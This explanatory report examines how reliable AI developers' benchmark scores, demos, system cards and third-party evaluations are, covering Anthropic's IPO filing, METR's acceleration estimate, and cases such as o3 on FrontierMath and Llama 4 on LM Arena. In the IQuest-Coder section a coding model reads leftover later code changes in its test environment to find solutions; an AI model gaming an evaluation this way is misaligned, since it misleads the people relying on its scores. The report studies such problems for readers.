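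Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it added the determination and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, because the card assesses one model and the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the launch material would have missed the determination.

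The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence that this will happen, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The filing does not support a headline saying that Anthropic has observed a doubling.

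Phrasing a claim as an expectation does not remove the legal risk. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can be grounds for a suit if the company does not hold that opinion, or if the opinion is misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. The special protection Congress gives to forecasts by listed companies does not cover initial public offerings.

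This statement would deserve extra credit if it went against Anthropic's own interest, but Anthropic had reasons both to make it and to avoid it. Crossing the threshold brings burdens, including plans to record critical AI-development activity and to watch for security threats from staff and AI systems. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and an investor who agrees may see crossing the threshold as good news. Lawyers also like to list every plausible risk in a prospectus, since investors cannot easily sue over a danger the company warned them about. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought Anthropic played down the danger in the original filing.

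*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on its website in June, had made a more vivid claim than the filing, reporting that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Code is only an input to research, though, and Anthropic's own policy distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the pace of progress. The filing has no comparable figure, but its statement is about progress itself, and Anthropic explicitly called it a forecast.

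### How far to discount a launch

Critics of AI coverage argue that launches are advertising. A new model represents billions of dollars in spending and perhaps billions more in future investment, so they think readers should expect its documentation to promote it. They point to Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model turned known bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for an earlier model. But the test version of the browser lacked some of its defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, which the real browser no longer had. Without those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. Some commentators repeated the 72% figure without these qualifications.

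The critics are right that the 72% figure is a poor guide to how often the model could break into an up-to-date browser. But Anthropic itself reported the 4.4% figure, which strengthens the critics' case and which a company writing pure advertising would have left out. The example is therefore better evidence of careless reading than of a fault in the launch material.

The critics also suspect that a company may describe a powerful model and keep it private to build excitement, especially before a share sale. A similar argument broke out in June, when Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. According to 龙玥's *罕见！"AI巨头"呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备"自我升级"能力* ("Rare: an 'AI giant' calls for a global pause in AI development"), some critics dismissed the call as an attempt to use regulation against competitors. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school,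 replied that an AI lab contains marketers, lawyers, researchers chasing the next model, and people who sincerely worry about the future, so it is not a single actor. On this view, readers should ask who within the company wrote a statement and what that person stood to gain.

Defenders of the companies reply that warning customers about a product is an unlikely way to sell it. They also point out that developers have admitted to mistakes outsiders could hardly have found, such as accidentally training a model on its private reasoning, which could make that reasoning less trustworthy. Concern for their reputation also gives companies a reason to be honest, since a developer that launches several models a year needs reporters and customers to believe its next table of results. Testers can catch a false score for a public model within days. False claims can be exposed quickly even without access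 to the model, as when an OpenAI executive withdrew a claim about Erdős problems after a mathematician objected.

A company's concern for its reputation is the strongest reason to trust its claims when they are specific scores for public models, which outsiders can check. It offers little assurance about an unreleased model or a count of failed attempts, because nobody outside the company can catch an error. A company about to sell shares may also care more about the next month than about the next ten launches, although it then faces the heavier liability of a securities filing.

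Dismissing a developer's announcement as marketing can also be a mistake, as it would have been in two prominent cases. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its AlphaFold system could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. The organizers of a blind contest had scored the predictions, the system later became a standard tool in biology, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the solutions, so mathematicians could check them.

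A company can also understate its progress. Zinner reports that METR, which read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thought the public version made the acceleration look smaller than it was. A reader who automatically discounted Anthropic's public account would have moved further from METR's view.

The harm done by believing a false claim or ignoring a true one depends on the reader. A newspaper that prints a false claim can run a correction. A hospital that buys a useless diagnostic tool may harm patients, and a security team that ignores a true claim about hacking may leave its systems open to attack. If a claim has a 43% chance of being true, it is reasonable for the security team to start preparing, but the hospital should wait for better evidence.

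Rivals' denials need the same treatment as the original claims. A competitor loses customers if people believe the announcement, so it may deny the claim whether or not it is true. If a rival would deny a false claim with probability 0.6 and a true one with probability 0.4, a denial lowers the estimate of the reader who had reached 43% only to about 33%. A sceptic with no product to sell may still have a reputation for scepticism to protect. A denial deserves much more weight when it comes with something others can check, such as the line on which a proof fails or the older paper that already contained the answer.

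## How well do developers' scores and demonstrations hold up when others repeat them?

When outsiders rerun a simple question-and-answer test, they usually get close to the developer's score. Results differ more on tests where the model uses tools. The known causes are mostly differences in setup and a habit of publishing the best of several results.

### Comparisons across many models

Epoch AI, a research organization that also tests models, made the cleanest comparison. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard to answer even with a search engine. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's published score with its own result.

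| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
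| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which measures how much the score might vary by chance. A result above about 1.96 or below about -1.96 would have been significant, and the largest was 1.0.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations but weaker evidence against small ones, because a developer would have had to overstate a score by four to six points to fail the test. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so its row uses a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If scores were equally likely to fall on either side, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers' scores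 may therefore tend to be slightly high.

A broader study, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety fellowship program SPAR, found a larger gap. It covered 194 cases in which a developer and an outsider had scored the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

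The average gap of 5.0 points between developers' scores and outside scores is a rough figure. Most of the outside scores come from Artificial Analysis, which tests models under its own standard settings, so the gap reflects ordinary differences in harness as well as exaggeration. An AI model helped decide which entries were comparable. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that the project's audit of its own work found 27 problems, including arbitrary cutoffs for outliers. It also presents a 0.2-point gap, for one model on GPQA Diamond, as typical of the average, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0. Only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks have enough scores from both developers and outside testers, according to *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026).

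The gaps also vary widely around the average. A confidence interval of that width, from 194 pairs, implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Subtracting five points from every developer's score would therefore make many of the scores less accurate.

Organizations can report different scores for the same model even when none of them is selling it. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%. This figure measures disagreement rather than bias, because the organizations need not include the developer and the 5% threshold doesn't allow for chance.

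Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested a different suspicion, that models look better on the benchmarks developers report than on the ones they leave out. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

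For the test, they used nine benchmarks that at least one of eight big developers had reported and ten that none had, all from 2024 or later. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress at the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year. The researchers then shuffled the benchmarks into random groups many times. Between 10% and 37% of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so the result is not statistically significant.

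With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a modest advantage. It also crudely counts a benchmark as "optimized for" if a single developer reported it once. Google DeepMind funded the work and employed two of its five authors, although the team published its code.

### Where the gaps are widest

Scores can differ most on agent benchmarks, because the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, supplies its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on the coding test SWE-bench Verified changes the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect tends to be larger for weaker models. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists two published GPT-4o scores on the same test that differ by 15.6 points.

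More recently, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. The foundation therefore confirmed OpenAI's score, but only with the more powerful harness. The 63% was still the best score of any publicly released model. The higher score shows what Astra can do with a powerful harness, while the lower one is more useful for comparing it with rivals that were also tested with the standard harness.

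Scores for models with downloadable weights are also harder to repeat because many companies host these models and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests because of rate limits. The hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model, GLM-4.6, than an established one. These faults are most common in a model's first days, which is when outsiders want to test it.

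Nearly all these faults lower the outsider's score. Outsiders may not know which settings suit a model as well as its developer does, so some of the five-point gap in SPAR's data probably comes from outsiders getting less out of the models. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on one agent test through the company's own programming interface than through a standard one that many testers use. MiniMax has an interest in the higher score, but anyone can run the test through both interfaces.

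When an outsider's score differs from the developer's, the outsider's is sometimes the wrong one. In 2023 a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a much lower score on the knowledge test MMLU than Meta's paper had, even though the weights were identical. *Rollout Cards* puts the difference at 14.9 points. Hugging Face traced it to the way its testing software read the model's answers. Two other testing programs gave scores close to Meta's.

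*When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined 12 benchmark discussions on Hugging Face, and about half involved users who could not reproduce a reported score. People seldom start a discussion when a score matches, so this share does not measure how often reproduction fails.

### Choosing the tests and the rivals

A developer can make a model look better by choosing which scores to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. A reader comparing two new models may therefore find few benchmarks that both developers reported.

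Developers also describe the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents it as a coding test, but only 54% of the releases that used it described it that way. Others filed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Over 2025, developers highlighted mathematics, coding and general-knowledge tests less often and agent tests more often. All 12 strategic-planning benchmarks in the collection dated from that year. The shift happened partly because the older tests had become too easy, but it also means that launch tables include more agent tests, the kind on which repeated measurements agree least.

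Developers seem to keep using a benchmark after it has been criticized. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that published research contradicts. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark came after the criticism. An outsider who reruns a faulty test will get the same faulty score, so agreement between two testers is not evidence that the test is sound.

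Developers often copy rivals' scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Developers copied some or all of the rivals' scores in 22 of them and reran the rivals under one setup in only eight. A copied score may be months old and come from a weaker harness. OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o is a mild example of comparing scores obtained under different conditions. It listed 88.7% on MMLU for GPT-4o, which had reasoned step by step before answering, while the rivals had answered directly. GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*. OpenAI's caption disclosed the difference, which was only 1.5 points.

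OpenAI changed some rivals' scores within hours of the Astra launch. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% in the first copy to 78% about three hours later, then rose to 83% by the next day. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. Other changes raised rivals' scores, including those of two Anthropic models on a health test. OpenAI said it was making fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. These mixed changes fit a rushed correction better than a plan to hurt Anthropic, but anyone who copied the table that afternoon had a wrong figure for a rival. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, suggested that companies explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

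### The best of ten runs

Chance alone can produce an inflated score if a developer runs a test several times and reports the best result. Suppose a model answers each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly with probability 0.85. The standard error of one run is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 points.

If the developer runs the test ten times and reports the best score, that score will probably be too high. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score should be about 1.54 × 2.5 ≈ 3.9 points too high, at nearly 89%. An outsider who runs the test once will most likely get something near 85% and may suspect cheating, even though every run was honest and the model never improved.

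The 3.9 points are near the upper limit for this kind of luck, because real questions vary in difficulty. A model might always get 70% of the questions right, always get 10% wrong, and have a 75% chance on each of the rest. It would also average 85%, but its runs would vary by only 1.4 points, and the best of ten would be about 2.1 points too high. The full 2.5 points still matter for predicting how the model would do on new questions of the same kind.

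Scores can vary more than this between runs on agent tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one unchanged setup on LiveMCPBench, a test with 95 tool-using tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Chance in the model's answers would account for a standard deviation of at most about 4.7 points. The grader adds more variation because it is also an AI model and writes new marking criteria for each run. A developer who published the best run would have overstated the average by 7.4 points.

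Choosing among settings has the same effect as choosing among runs. OpenAI's Astra post states that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so each score is the highest from several effort settings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found a similar pattern with prompts for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. Most of the models had published scores above their median across a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that this need not be deliberate, because a developer may just report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

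The mean of ten runs does not, on average, overstate a model's true score, and it varies less than the score from a single run. Anthropic's 25-trial average for Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of good practice.

A developer can also give the model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a 50% chance on every task, and its attempts are independent, four attempts raise its score to 94%. This measurement is legitimate for users who can check the answers and pick a correct one, as when a program has to pass certain tests. It is misleading when shown beside the score of a rival model that had only one attempt. Epoch AI looked for signs that developers had used repeated sampling and voting to raise their GPQA scores and found none.

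### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is harder to catch by repeating a test, because a model that has memorized the answers will score just as well when an outsider runs it, so researchers have to look for it indirectly. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) paired 100 benchmark tasks with similar tasks from the same software projects and asked models to name the file that needed changing. A model that had seen the benchmark in training should do better on the benchmark tasks than on the similar ones.

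With three guesses, GPT-4.1 named the right file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. This pattern suggests contamination, but the confidence intervals for the gaps run from about −13 points to +28 or more, so either gap could be due to chance. The comparison tasks were also public, so the models may have seen them too, in which case the gaps would understate the effect of contamination.

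### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said that o3, given a great deal of computing time, had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%.

Epoch AI created FrontierMath with problems from expert mathematicians, and OpenAI paid for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that the two organizations agreed to keep the funding quiet until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Some of the mathematicians did not know who was paying. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for testing, and said it should have been more open with contributors.

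When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it within days and got a score of about 10%, 15 points below the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. Chance cannot explain the gap. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, which gives the difference a standard error of about 3.7 points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing time, or that the different sets of problems mattered. OpenAI staff said they had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, also said the public o3 was a different model, so the 25% score came from a system that customers never received.

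Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They are right about the secrecy, because readers in December could not have known that the company reporting the score had seen the questions. But the later result is some evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI had most of the solutions, so a model that had memorized them would probably have scored far above 10%.

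GPT-5 scored about 25% on the benchmark's main tiers in Epoch AI's own test in August 2025, only eight months after the o3 announcement. Readers were right to doubt that the released version of o3 could score 25%, but dismissing the figure altogether would have misled them about where models were heading.

### Meta's Llama 4 on LM Arena

LM Arena rates models by having visitors to its website vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version whose weights people could download.

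Users soon noticed that the version on LM Arena wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable one did not. LM Arena said that Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LM Arena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers, and tightened its rules. It also added the downloadable version to the rankings, where it came 32nd.

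A Meta executive denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not run the team that built Llama 4, but his remark fits what LM Arena had already found. Other Llama 4 scores were not necessarily inflated. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between Maverick's published score and Epoch AI's was small enough to be due to chance.

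A study led by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, counted 27 private variants that Meta had also tested on LM Arena before the launch. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest-rated one would still have scored about two standard deviations above its true rating by chance. Cohere competes with Meta, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the arena's practices may put Cohere at a particular disadvantage. LM Arena disputed parts of the study.

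### IQuest-Coder and the version history

In January 2026 a Chinese team released IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of much larger models. Each task in that benchmark gives the model a real software project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug. These projects usually record every change in a program called Git. The harness is supposed to remove all changes made after the starting point, since one of them is the fix.

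A developer who goes by Xeophon found that IQuest's model had been looking up later changes left in the test environment and reading the solutions, The Decoder reported. The model had attracted wide attention by then. The team corrected the environment, reran the test and lowered the model's score to 76.2%.

The 5.2-point drop amounts to 26 of the 500 tasks. IQuest-Coder was still a strong model for its size, so people who dismissed the whole result overcorrected. The mistake was in the harness, and there is no public evidence that the team made it on purpose. Outsiders could find it because they could see how the model had worked through the tasks. With only a table of final scores, they could have noticed only that the number looked too good for a model of that size.

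### Demonstrations

A video can mislead viewers about a model's speed, how much help it had, and what it saw. On 6 December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat aloud about drawings, cups and games. Google later confirmed to Bloomberg that the video's makers had given the model still images and written prompts, and added the voice afterward. In the video's description, Google disclosed that it had shortened the delays and answers, but not that it had used still images and written prompts or added the voice later. In one scene, the model appeared to recognize rock-paper-scissors by watching, but according to Google's blog post, the actual prompt included three pictures of hands and the hint that it was a game.

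The model had produced the answers, so the video was evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures, but not that it could hold a live conversation about moving images. Within six months, both OpenAI and Google were showing assistants that could do that, and OpenAI demonstrated its assistant live on stage.

In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer. In one video, Cognition claimed to show Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs a YouTube channel, reviewed the video and tried the job himself. He objected that the customer had asked for something else, that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written, and that Devin took hours, while he needed about 36 minutes for the job. The video did show an agent writing and debugging code over many steps, which was unusual at the time. The dispute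 was mainly about whether Devin had done the Upwork job in the video's title.

Neither the video nor the criticism could show how often Devin succeeded. In January 2025 the research company Answer.AI reported results from 20 tasks of its own. Devin completed three and failed 14, and the results of the other three were unclear. The test was small and run by a few users, but the report included failures as well as successes.

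To repeat a demonstration, others need the exact prompt and files, the model version, the settings and tools, and a note of any human help. The developer should also state how many attempts it made, and the recording should run in real time or mark its cuts. Even then, results may differ between runs, so an outsider should repeat the task several times and then change a detail, such as the order of the pictures or a file name. If the model fails after that change, the demonstration was real but showed very little about what the model can do for other people.

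## What can system cards and evaluators with special access confirm?

Outsiders can rerun many of the tests behind the scores in a launch table. A system card also contains results that almost nobody outside the company can repeat, such as how much a model with its safeguards off would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Readers can check whether the company described the test and whether the result supports the company's conclusion, but they have to trust that the staff ran the test as described and tried hard to get the model's best performance.

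That effort matters because weak elicitation lowers scores, and in this part of the card a low score can benefit the company. A company wants its model to score high on coding in a launch table, but a low score on dangerous biology makes the model look safer and lets the company release it with fewer safeguards.

### Test results without a threshold

In 2025, critics argued that most of the results in the safety chapters published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not support the companies' conclusions. One of their examples was OpenAI's o3, which was tested on four biology evaluations. OpenAI thought the first was almost too easy for o3, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so o3 was still below the company's high-risk threshold. It did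 not explain why expert-level scores fell short of that threshold or what score would have reached it. A reader who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that o3 had reached it. The scores don't prove that o3 was dangerous, though, since fixing a laboratory procedure on paper is easier than carrying it out.

The critics also complained that the tests did too little to draw out the models' abilities. When other researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests with more effort, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had correctly concluded that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests could not support that conclusion. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

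*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard to fix such problems, with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. For example, a company should publish a sample question and state how many questions the test had, which safeguards were on, how human experts did, and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. If a detail could help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body instead, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. This largely answers the objection that safety reports have to be vague. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a clear account of a bad test.

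In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Each company could improve by copying the others, because 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one of them. None of the companies printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong.

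All three authors had also helped write STREAM, and the grading took some judgment, although they invited the companies to object. The reports they picked were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably worse.

Missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easier format in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended asking for all the right answers, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a gap the easier format didn't show. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its other models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken the virology test in its harder format.

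Some later cards are easier to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a summary of tests by METR. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own safety thresholds. An evaluator named in a system card therefore doesn't necessarily endorse everything in the card.

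### What evaluators get, and on what terms

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that it accepts no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access and free tokens to use their models.

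The terms of access differ between projects. METR tested internal models from four companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

| Project | What METR received | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Use of internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR could publish |
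| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the text |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of access to the model | A chance to edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
| AI research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information |

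METR's need for access probably threatens its independence more than the free tokens do. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back, and an agreement can limit what METR publishes. METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential information, and that the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

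Still, METR has published sharp criticism of a company that gave it access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a May review, METR (2026) called the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an employee survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

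An evaluator can judge a redaction only if it sees the full text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions. METR cautioned at the time that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

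Government evaluators don't depend on donations, but they can also lack access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but could not verify how well the final version of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. Governments may also not publish what they find. Mowshowitz's *AI #172* reports that in June 2026 the US government told its evaluator, CAISI, to stop publishing evaluations.

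### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment of AI research at Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR examined whether the capabilities of Anthropic's internal models were growing faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI.

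*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. METR was therefore analyzing Anthropic's own results, and an error in Anthropic's testing could have carried over into METR's estimate.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. By that measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

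The estimate depended heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

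METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, so without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR considered the 80% figure very uncertain. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

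Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic made heavy redactions. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether a finding depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For example, it found nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

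Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recommends that Congress request the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their findings probably do not just reflect their expectations. METR's staff disagreed with one another about some of the findings, and the published range is wide enough to accommodate the disagreement.

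Data on Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the company had made one jump, with its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that. With more of the unreleased models in the data, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. METR placed each internal model on the timeline by the date most employees could use it, a date outsiders can't see.

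### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic told the public in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, but that its research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR thought the report understated the acceleration.

The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. But according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

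The number two mattered because of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said the models might plausibly already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic determined in its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold.

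In August, Anthropic's public account erred on the low side. Its wording was close to the company's private estimate, and there is no evidence that the company invented a number. But the account left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic's own staff were.

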